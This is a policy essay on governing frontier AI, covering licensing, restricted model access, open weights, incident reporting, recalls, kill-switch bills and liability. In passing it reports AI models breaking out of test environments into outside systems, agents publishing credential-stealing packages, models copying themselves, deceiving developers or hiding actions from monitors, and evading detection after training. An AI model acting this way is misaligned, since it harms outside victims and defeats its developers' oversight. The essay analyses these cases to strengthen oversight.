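Patients don't need a licence for prescription drugs, because a licensed professional takes responsibility for each use. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the category covers drugs that are unsafe "except under the supervision of a practitioner licensed by law". The Code treats a drug dispensed without a prescription as misbranded, and selling it is a crime. In a case on Justia, a jury convicted a doctor and a Mrs DeFreese over sales of amphetamine without a prescription, and the court sentenced both to a year on each count.

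Companies that supply opioids and other controlled drugs must also register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and keep complete records for two years. DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023) found that a distributor had failed to report thousands of unusually large orders for two opioids, and that its continued registration was inconsistent with the public interest. The distributor could see a pattern that no single pharmacist could. AI developers are in a similar position because they can see what all their customers ask for.

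The prescription model could suit a few rare AI tasks. For example, a university biosafety officer might have to sign each request for help with a dangerous virus. This approach could hardly cover an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day.

### A licence to train large models

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and would have to submit a plan for managing the risks, including how it would shut the system down. Cloud providers and data centers that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get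 automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable. If a developer broke certain prohibitions, the regulator could take away its licences, delete its AI systems and have the developer prosecuted.

The compute licence would cover fairly small facilities. A hundred or so of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Running at exactly that speed, a data center would need this long for a training run at the threshold:

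10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years

No single unlicensed data center could therefore train a covered model in a useful time. But ten data centers just below the limit could together train one in about four months, if they ran at full speed and lost nothing in coordination. To prevent this, someone has to add up the computing power a customer buys from different providers. European chemical sellers do something similar when they write the amount sold on the buyer's licence. A training licence could also carry a running total, which smaller providers would then have to check.

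Avin's *AI Regulation* proposes a similar system as a flow chart. Developers would need permission to train high-risk models, providers of computing power would block developers on a sanctions list, and training a model without a licence would be illegal. The chart also lists threats the system does not address, including misuse by well-funded, unidentified attackers. Identity checks would not stop such attackers if they had no record and a plausible front company.

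If a regulator licensed developers instead of approving their models one at a time, it could stop a company that lied about one model from training any others. The licence would also apply before training, so it could set conditions for internal tests like those in which models broke into outside systems in 2026. But a regulator may hesitate to shut down a company that millions of customers rely on, so it would also need smaller penalties, such as suspending the right to start new training runs.

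### An AI driver's licence

A licensing law could also cover ordinary users. Under one version of an "AI driver's licence", people would study online for five to twelve hours, pass a test and show identification before they could use advanced AI. Companies that served unlicensed users would face penalties. The scheme would not include a background check, because one would make it slower, more expensive and less popular.

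Training might help people who trust a model too much or give an agent more access than it needs, but it would not stop a terrorist, who could also pass the test. A background check would help a little, but it would wrongly refuse many people. Suppose ten million people apply for a licence and ten of them are planning an attack. If the check catches three of the ten and wrongly refuses 1 percent of everyone else, about 100,000 innocent people lose access and seven attackers get a licence.

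The figures are invented, but any check on a large population has this problem. The problem shrinks if the law requires a license only for the few functions that could help with mass killing. With 10,000 applicants, the same error rate would exclude about 100 innocent people, and officials would have time to ask each applicant's employer why the work required those functions. An attacker without a job in the field would find it much harder to qualify.

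### Who could use Claude Mythos

The developers' own schemes are closer to this narrow kind of licence. Anthropic gave the first version of Mythos, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that defenders would have a head start. Its *Project Glasswing* names the launch partners, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the next group, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives more recent terms.

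| 2026 | Who had access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April, Mythos Preview | 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software | $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output, with Anthropic covering up to $100 million of use |
| 2 June, Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access |
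| November, Mythos 5.2 | Security teams and life scientists who pass one of two verification programmes | $8 and $40 per million tokens, with Anthropic keeping data for 30 days by default |

(A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.)

Anthropic chose the June group because an attack on any of them could do great damage. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access, but it leaves out nearly everyone else who would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic put that number at hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers, and it had admitted about 200 by then.

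On 9 June the company announced Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Fable 5 blocked some risky questions about hacking and biology and switched users who asked them to an older model. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and customers who pass the vetting get the version with fewer restrictions. The restrictions seem to make little difference to most users. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent.

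Anthropic has extended this method to its cheaper models through its Cyber Verification Program, which reduces safeguards for vetted organisations doing authorised security work. SecurityWeek reported that the programme would expand to include tasks such as confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that access to Mythos-class models would follow. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme, and the company limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners for a few days in the summer.

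Axios describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a new center of power in cybersecurity because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that is refused access to a model such as Mythos lacks the rights that an applicant for an explosives licence has, even if the firm's main competitor was accepted. The government must license any explosives applicant who meets the conditions in the statute. It must decide within 90 days, give written reasons for a refusal and hold a hearing on request, after which the applicant can go to a federal appeals court. A legislature could leave the vetting of security firms to developers but require them to publish their criteria, meet a deadline and accept appeals to a public body.

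Developers also need to know in advance which facts about their users the law will require them to establish. The export controls of June 2026 applied to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, and did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic cut off all its customers anyway, to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advises companies to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. With the government's permission, Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations.

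### Rules on what users may do

AI users need to follow rules for use even if they are licensed, just as licensed drivers have to obey the speed limit. These rules come from developers' contracts, duties on deployers (companies and public bodies that use someone else's model) and criminal law.

Developers' usage policies forbid customers to use a model for purposes such as making weapons or breaking into computers. Developers can enforce these policies by looking for suspicious requests and closing accounts, but only if they can see the requests, which is why Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days. Some customers, such as banks, may not want a supplier to hold their data, so Anthropic is preparing a system that runs automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Closing an account is a mild punishment, since the customer can open another with a rival. European chemical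 sellers report suspicious buyers to a national contact point, and AI developers could do the same.

Once its postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect, the EU AI Act will require deployers of those systems to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they will have to stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities.

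The EU AI Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems would do little against a catastrophe. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as someone at home who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen. A company's general-purpose research agent may also fall outside the high-risk list. A legislature could write similar duties for anyone who gives a highly capable agent access to laboratory equipment, power grids or large sums of money.

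Criminal law already covers the worst uses. In the United States, developing a biological agent for use as a weapon is punishable by up to life in prison, whether or not the offender used AI. A usage policy adds little deterrence, because someone willing to risk life in prison, or to die in the attack, will not worry about losing an account.

Rules for use work better on people who have something to lose and no wish to hurt anyone. Suppose a university laboratory connects an AI agent to its ordering account and sets no spending limit because nobody thought of it. A rule requiring a limit, with occasional inspections, would probably fix this in most laboratories, because the staff want to comply and would fear for their funding if they didn't.

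Rules for use are also written as if the user decides what the AI system does. In 2026, models broke into outside systems during evaluations. The evaluators worked for some of the world's most experienced developers and would have qualified for almost any user licence. They did not intend to attack anyone, and serious computer crimes generally require intent. Rules for users can reduce this danger only indirectly, by limiting what an agent can reach when it does something unexpected.

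### Open models and resold accounts

By late 2026 there was some evidence of how well restricted access holds up. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models.

Resold access is a familiar problem from drug and explosives law, where a licensed buyer passes the goods to someone who could not have bought them. AI developers can detect it more easily than a chemical seller can, because the customer has to come back to the developer's computers for every answer. If an account that belongs to a ten-person security firm suddenly sends requests around the clock from 30 countries, the developer can suspend it the same day. A careful reseller would keep the volume low, which at least limits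 the damage. A licensing law could require developers to look for such patterns and report them, as drug distributors must report unusual orders. (Whether a careless developer should also pay the victims is a question for liability law.)

Open-weight models are much harder to deal with. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a longer gap in hacking ability in October. Benchmarks only roughly measure how much a model could help a criminal. The closed models that developers keep to themselves or share only with selected partners may also be further ahead.

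These gaps suggest how long a licence for buyers remains useful. If a closed model gains the ability to find serious flaws in most software in January, and open models follow six or seven months later, attackers can download a model with that ability in July or August. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

A six-month head start is useful in cybersecurity. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and later attackers can't exploit the ones they repair. However, repairs are slower than discoveries, so part of the head start is wasted. The same head start would achieve much less against biological weapons. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to reach the public after scientists published the virus's genome, even though everyone knew which virus to work on.

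The British report described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the observed attacks. One would expect this if most attackers had only second-best models, so the report does not show that restricted access failed. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if Mythos had gone on general sale without safeguards in April. But the report does confirm that people who can't get a restricted model will use an open one, and that a few will get the restricted model anyway.

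### Why nobody can license a downloaded copy

A developer could require identification before letting anyone download a model, but the first customer could then post the file on a website that doesn't require it. Later users could run the model on their own computers without leaving a record for anyone to inspect. They could also remove its safeguards with far less computing power than it takes to train a new model.

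ControlAI's compute licence would miss most of this. A server with eight H100 chips can run many open-weight models, but it has less than a tenth of the computing power at which the licence begins. Lowering the limit enough to include that server would also require thousands of universities and ordinary businesses to get licences, and an attacker could still rent computing power abroad.

A regulator can punish the developer for the release, but cannot get the model back.

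### The case for open release and the case against

Open models have large benefits, some of which restricted access can't provide. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to another company. Outside researchers can study how a model works and find faults that its developer missed. A small security firm that Anthropic never selected for access can use a good open model to check its clients' software, which matters because few of the organisations that need such tools have been admitted. Open models also protect customers from losing access because of someone else's decision. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, its customers lost both models at once, whereas no order could have removed a model from computers the customers controlled.

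Supporters also argue that concentrated control is itself dangerous. If a handful of companies decide who may use the most capable AI, those companies and the governments that supervise them gain a great deal of power over everyone else. This is a serious concern, and it grows as licensing becomes stricter.

The argument for restriction depends on how much harm one user could do. If a model helps criminals write better fraudulent emails, the benefits of openness may well outweigh the harm, and society can adapt as the harm appears. But someone who downloaded a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus might kill millions of people, and no later decision could reverse that. Hospitals can protect patient records by running an open model themselves, but this benefit would not justify the risk, especially since they could use an older or less capable open model instead.

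A regulator should therefore judge an open release as though the developer were selling the model to everyone with its safeguards removed. Most models would pass this test today. If a model failed, the developer could still offer it to vetted customers through its own service, so legitimate users would keep access but lose some privacy and independence.

Avin suggests how such a model could become open later. The developer would keep exclusive control for some years, much as a drug company does until its patent expires. Independent auditors would then re-examine the model at regular intervals, considering how well society had adapted to its abilities. If they found it safe enough, the developer or someone else could release it openly; otherwise, a national body or an international consortium would take it over.

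A country acting alone has little reason to keep a model exclusive for several years while foreign open models are only months behind. Once a comparable model is free to download, holding back the domestic one protects hardly anyone and deprives local users of its benefits. The country would do better to use the months before then to repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, prepare for epidemics, and persuade the governments of other leading developers to adopt the same test for open release.

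## Finding danger after release and withdrawing the product

No approval system will catch every dangerous model. In the illustrative calculation with one test, a fifth of the unsafe models reached the market, so the law also needs a way to find and withdraw them after release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once other people have copied it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers far more easily than a carmaker can recall a car, but it first has to learn that something is wrong.

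### How consumer law learns from injuries

An American company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if it has information that reasonably suggests its product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours, though a company that is unsure can normally take up to ten working days to investigate first. This duty applies even if nobody has been injured, though companies usually discover defects because someone has been injured.

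After a hearing, the commission can order a company to stop selling a product, warn the public, and offer a repair, replacement or refund. A contested hearing can take years, so the commission negotiates nearly all recalls.

Peloton recalled its Tread+ treadmill 29 months after it began receiving reports that the machine was pulling people and objects under its rear end. The reports began in December 2018, but Peloton didn't tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission until 4 March 2021. By then there were more than 150 reports, including 13 injuries and the death of a child. The commission warned the public on 17 April. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, then agreed on 5 May to recall about 125,000 treadmills. It later paid a penalty of about $19 million, mostly for reporting late. Most of the delay came from Peloton, since the commission got a recall two months after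 the company reported the problem.

When a danger is urgent, the commission can skip its own hearing and sue. *15 USC 2061* defines a product as "imminently hazardous" if it presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. A federal court can then order a recall or let the government seize the goods, even if the product complies with an existing safety rule. Unlike with a ban, the commission doesn't have to compare costs and benefits before it sues, but a judge still has to find the risk unreasonable.

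This definition doesn't require an injury either. But when the government used the power against all-terrain vehicles in December 1987, roughly 900 people had died in accidents with them since 1982. The manufacturers agreed to stop selling new three-wheeled models and did not have to refund existing owners.

### What counts as an AI incident

Frontier AI laws require developers to report particular kinds of incident, but they differ over whether someone must already have been harmed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the Institute for Law & AI, and the institute's accompanying recommendations for California point out that three of the four "critical safety incidents" in California's SB 53 depend on harm. Theft of a model, or loss of control over it, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer wouldn't have to report a foreign government's theft of its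 frontier model if no one was hurt. A third category covers only harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which a developer can't judge with confidence.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter. It counts any unauthorised access to a model's parameters and any loss of control, even if no one is hurt. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could still argue that a model was never out of control if it broke out of a test while pursuing its assigned task.

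Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", but the Act defines the term only for finished AI systems. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

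LawAI observes that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which would leave out OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and LawAI argues that these include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. This reading is sensible, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the Commission's AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

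A blocked attempt at misuse falls outside all three definitions. Suppose a customer spends a week asking a model how to grow a dangerous virus, and a filter stops the last and most useful answer. Nobody has stolen the model, lost control of it or suffered any harm, so the developer does not have to file an incident report. By contrast, a European shop that became suspicious and refused to sell the same person a bomb-making chemical would have to report the attempt within 24 hours.

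Another approach is to require reports before any incident. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced in June that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities.

### One day, three days or fifteen

*Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, gives the same two deadlines as SB 53, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act shortened the longer one.

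| Law or proposal | Usual deadline | Deadline if life is at imminent risk |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 15 days | 24 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | 72 hours | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | None stated |

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice accept firmer deadlines. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

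None of these deadlines would stop a fast cyberattack. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours and did about $10 billion of damage, ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe. If an AI agent started with ten infected machines and the number doubled every hour, it would reach a million machines in under 17 hours, before even the 24-hour report was due. Only the developer's own monitoring, with authority to stop the agent immediately, could be fast enough. A report within 24 or 72 hours could still help other companies fix the same vulnerability before the next attack, but a report after 15 days would mostly help investigators.

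The choice of deadline matters much more in an epidemic. Suppose a developer learns that its model helped someone release a virus that has infected 100 people, with cases doubling every three days. There would be about 126 cases after 24 hours, 200 after 72 hours, and 3,200 after 15 days. The 24-hour deadline should apply here because lives are at imminent risk, but a developer unsure of the danger might use a longer one.

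A 15-day reporting deadline is adequate for harm that takes months to prepare. If a group needs six months to build a weapon and the developer notices in the second month, the police would still have more than three months to find the group. But the law would first have to require developers to report such a discovery.

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe that it happened. Anthropic found one of its 2026 test incidents at least six months after it happened, and Hugging Face described the July break-in publicly five days before OpenAI did. A 72-hour deadline is of little use if the developer takes six months to discover the incident. Starting the deadline at discovery also gives developers some reason not to look, which is why LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Legislators could also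 let victims and customers report incidents directly to the regulator, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act does by allowing confidential reports from members of the public.

### What a recall means for a hosted model

A developer can withdraw a hosted model by suspending the accounts that are causing trouble, disabling one function such as web access, cutting off all customers, or switching them to an older version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o and found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It began restoring the previous version three days after the update and finished about a day later.

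Going back to an older version of a model works only if that version is safe. The two versions often come from the same original training run, so they may share the flaw that made the newer one dangerous. A developer therefore has to keep an older version ready and test it for the same flaw before relying on it. Even if the older version is safe, customers may have built software that needs the newer model's abilities.

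Cutting off customers doesn't stop the developer from using the model. The developer's staff may still have agents writing code or running experiments with access to the company's own systems. According to LawAI, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, so withdrawing OpenAI's products from sale would not have stopped it. A full recall has to end internal use too, and shut down any copies the model has made of itself. The developer should keep one secured copy for investigators, although somebody could steal it.

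Cheaper withdrawals let regulators act on weaker evidence. Suppose that shutting down a widely used model costs its users $1 billion a day and officials need three days to investigate a warning. If the catastrophe they fear would do $1 trillion of damage, the pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by at least 0.3 percentage points. If a safe older version can do 90 percent of the work, the pause costs $300 million and needs to lower the chance by only 0.03 points. A legislature could make it much easier to justify acting on an early warning by requiring developers to keep a tested fallback.

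### Who can order a shutdown

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also consider requiring intermediate steps, such as slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and offer it through a hosted service or similar means, so a well-funded developer with no sales would be exempt.

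The bill announced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) would let the Secretary order a system's shutdown only after determining that an incident "has occurred". This is narrower than the power the announcement describes, which covers any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Some incidents involve no injury, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor. But if testers found that a model could design a pandemic virus, and nobody had used it to do so, the Secretary would have no incident to act on.

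The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and a developer shouldn't face a shutdown order for misbehavior that a test was meant to provoke. However, the exclusion might also cover a model that broke into another company's systems during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the model left that environment. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

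Once the Secretary issued an order, the company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and notify users where it could. Officials would then verify the shutdown themselves. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. It could also appeal to a federal court. Refusing to obey the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

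The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend a model before any incident occurs. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), the order could cover the model's development and internal use as well as its release. An independent verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the very largest developers would have to hire such an organisation, so the Secretary would depend mainly on incident reports for the others.

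The three current federal proposals would also let the government block dangerous models. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act's emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A model already attacking hospitals would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether a model with a newly discovered ability would, since the danger may depend on how soon a criminal finds out about it. A legislature could avoid disputes over such cases by listing findings that justify a temporary suspension on their own, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's computers.

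The European Commission has had similar powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate the model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. Under the AI Act, recalling an AI system can mean disabling it, which suits hosted software better than the older idea of getting goods back from customers. These powers apply to the European market, so a developer that withdrew a model there could keep selling it in the United States. It is also doubtful whether they apply to a model that a developer uses only internally.

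### When the first injury is the catastrophe

Peloton's treadmill led to more than 150 reports and one death before it was recalled. A recall system tolerates some early injuries because they reveal the defect in time to prevent the rest. This approach fails if the first serious harm from an AI model is also the worst.

How badly it fails depends on how many small incidents come before a large one. Suppose a regulator withdraws a model after its fifth harmful incident, and incidents of different sizes arrive in random order. If 1 harmful incident in 100 is a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of the first five is a catastrophe is about 5 percent:

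1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

If 1 in 5 is a catastrophe, the chance is about 67 percent.

Supporters of incident reporting reply that the regulator doesn't have to wait for harm, because near misses provide much of the same information. Suppose that, in the second case, there are ten near misses for every harmful incident and developers report them all. Then only 1 in 55 reported events is a catastrophe, and the chance that the first five include one falls to about 9 percent.

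The nuclear industry had a warning before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the fuel, but the company didn't pass on the warning. Eighteen months later, the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with the reactor near full power, and about half of its core melted.

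Officials had a record of the Ohio incident, but somebody also had to work out what could have happened under worse conditions and tell the other plants. SB 53 is weak on both points. LawAI notes that a developer's report need only give the date, a "short and plain" description of what happened, the reason the incident is reportable, and whether it happened during internal use. The law doesn't let California's emergency office require a follow-up report or share reports with other developers whose systems may have the same fault.

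LawAI recommends that California require frontier developers to report theft of an unreleased model, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not any harm results. An inspector can check whether these events happened without judging how much they increased the risk of catastrophe. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, not just those above the compute threshold. Developers would also report near misses and keep evidence for five years. LawAI also recommends letting the state compel testimony and examine the systems involved.

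Developers would also have to report serious misuse attempts that their safeguards blocked, and any method that reliably defeats those safeguards, for the reports to give useful warning of misuse. They should report how often they ran the model and under what conditions, because incident counts are hard to interpret without that information. Ten escapes in a year could mean that a model has become more dangerous, or only that its developer ran ten times as many tests.

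Developers will report more problems if reporting doesn't automatically lead to a fine. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who report an accidental violation to a confidential system within ten days. LawAI suggests similar protection for AI developers. This seems reasonable for honest mistakes, as long as the regulator can still suspend the model.

Finding danger after release also requires someone to investigate. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a November proposal for a board that would cover both cybersecurity and AI. The government dismissed every member of an earlier Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. That board existed only by executive order and couldn't compel evidence. Congress could better protect a new board by creating it in statute and giving it the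 power to demand records.

If investigators find that near misses are becoming more serious, officials may want to slow development without withdrawing a model. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities and require meaningful human oversight.

Near misses help only if they resemble the catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a database during a test reveals something about how a larger cyberattack might happen, but very little about whether a terrorist group is secretly using a model to design a virus. The number of reports can also fall without the models becoming safer. If developers train models against the misbehaviour they detect, the models may stop misbehaving, or they may misbehave only where it goes undetected. A regulator couldn't tell which from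 the number of reports, so it would need access to a random sample of the developer's records, and staff who could search them for incidents the developer missed.

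## Using liability and insurance to back up the rules

A regulator will miss some dangerous models even if it can search a developer's records, and a developer that breaks the rules may face only a small fine. Liability law gives developers another reason to be careful, because people they injure can sue for damages. In the United States it already applies to AI, since everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to hurt others. Liability deters ordinary accidents much better than catastrophes, which could cost more than any developer can pay.

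### What a victim has to prove

The three main liability rules can lead to different results in the same case. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example in which researchers testing a new model ask it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages millions of machines. Suppose some of those machines belong to a hospital, which sues the developer.

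| Rule | What the hospital must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused foreseeable damage | Showing what a careful developer would have done |
| Strict liability for defective products | The model is a product, it was defective when sold, and the defect caused the damage | The developer never sold the model |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Testing such a model is abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the damage | Courts rarely add to the list of such activities |

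Negligence is the hospital's best claim. Courts treat violating a safety statute, or standards the rest of the industry follows, as strong evidence of carelessness. Compliance helps the developer but usually doesn't settle the case in its favor, so negligence law can require more than the regulator does.

Under strict liability, a company must pay even if it took reasonable care, but product law does not apply this standard to every defect. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and missing warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's blueprint, such as a hairline crack that makes a soda bottle explode, and the maker is strictly liable for it. For a design defect, most American courts weigh the design's risks against its usefulness. For a missing warning, they ask whether the maker acted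 reasonably. Every copy of an AI model is identical, so most claims would concern the model's design or warnings, and the victim would have to prove nearly as much as in a negligence case.

Abnormally dangerous activities include storing explosives in a populated area and keeping wild animals. Courts consider how large the danger is, whether reasonable care can remove it, how common the activity is and how much it is worth to society. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that frontier AI could qualify because only a few firms develop it and the harm could be unusually large. But courts usually stop applying the rule for such activities once a dangerous object has left its maker's control. The rule might therefore cover the escaped worm but not an open-weight model that a criminal downloaded.

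### How AI is becoming a product in law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless somebody substantially modifies them. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

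A directive takes effect between private parties only through national law, and each member state has until 9 December to pass its own. If a country misses the deadline, victims there can't rely on the directive against a developer and must use the older national rules.

The directive would leave much of the damage from an AI catastrophe uncompensated. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital or bank could not recover its losses from a cyberattack, and individuals cannot claim for property they use solely for work. A developer can also escape liability by showing that it had not yet put the model on the market, as in the tests of 2026. It has another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. This may help AI developers, since researchers have no reliable test for some of the worst dangers.

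The European Commission had proposed a second directive to help victims sue over carelessness with AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The incidents with AI agents have revived calls for such a law, including from Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

American courts have usually held that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one. Sharkey thinks they should drop this distinction for AI because AI can do harm at such scale, and a few judges have begun to move in that direction. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle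 in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the point nationally. It would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, among other grounds, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. Deployers could also be liable if they modified or misused a system. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. That sensibly directs lawsuits to the company that can fix the model, while letting victims sue the deployer if that company has failed.

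Members of Congress have since proposed other versions. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators from both parties want criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

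### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, is the standard account of when to regulate and when to rely on lawsuits. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely a lawsuit is, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because a company facing lawsuits can choose the cheapest precaution without waiting for a regulator to find it. AI developers know more than officials about their models, but not about terrorists' plans or the chance of a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan, who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate large developers as companies, warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because what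 they find may become evidence against them.

Legislators can reduce this problem by treating a failure to test as evidence of carelessness. They could also bar lawyers from using official reports of near misses as evidence in damages suits. American law already does this for the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, though victims can still prove the same facts in other ways.

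The second condition, ability to pay, clearly favors regulation. At $10 million a death, a catastrophe that kills a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, which is more than any company is worth.

After some catastrophes, lawsuits are also unlikely to be filed or to succeed. Human extinction would leave no survivors to bring a lawsuit, and a person who falls ill in an engineered epidemic may never learn that its makers used AI, let alone which model. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit damages because they consider enormous liability unfair, and that a final judgment can take years or decades.

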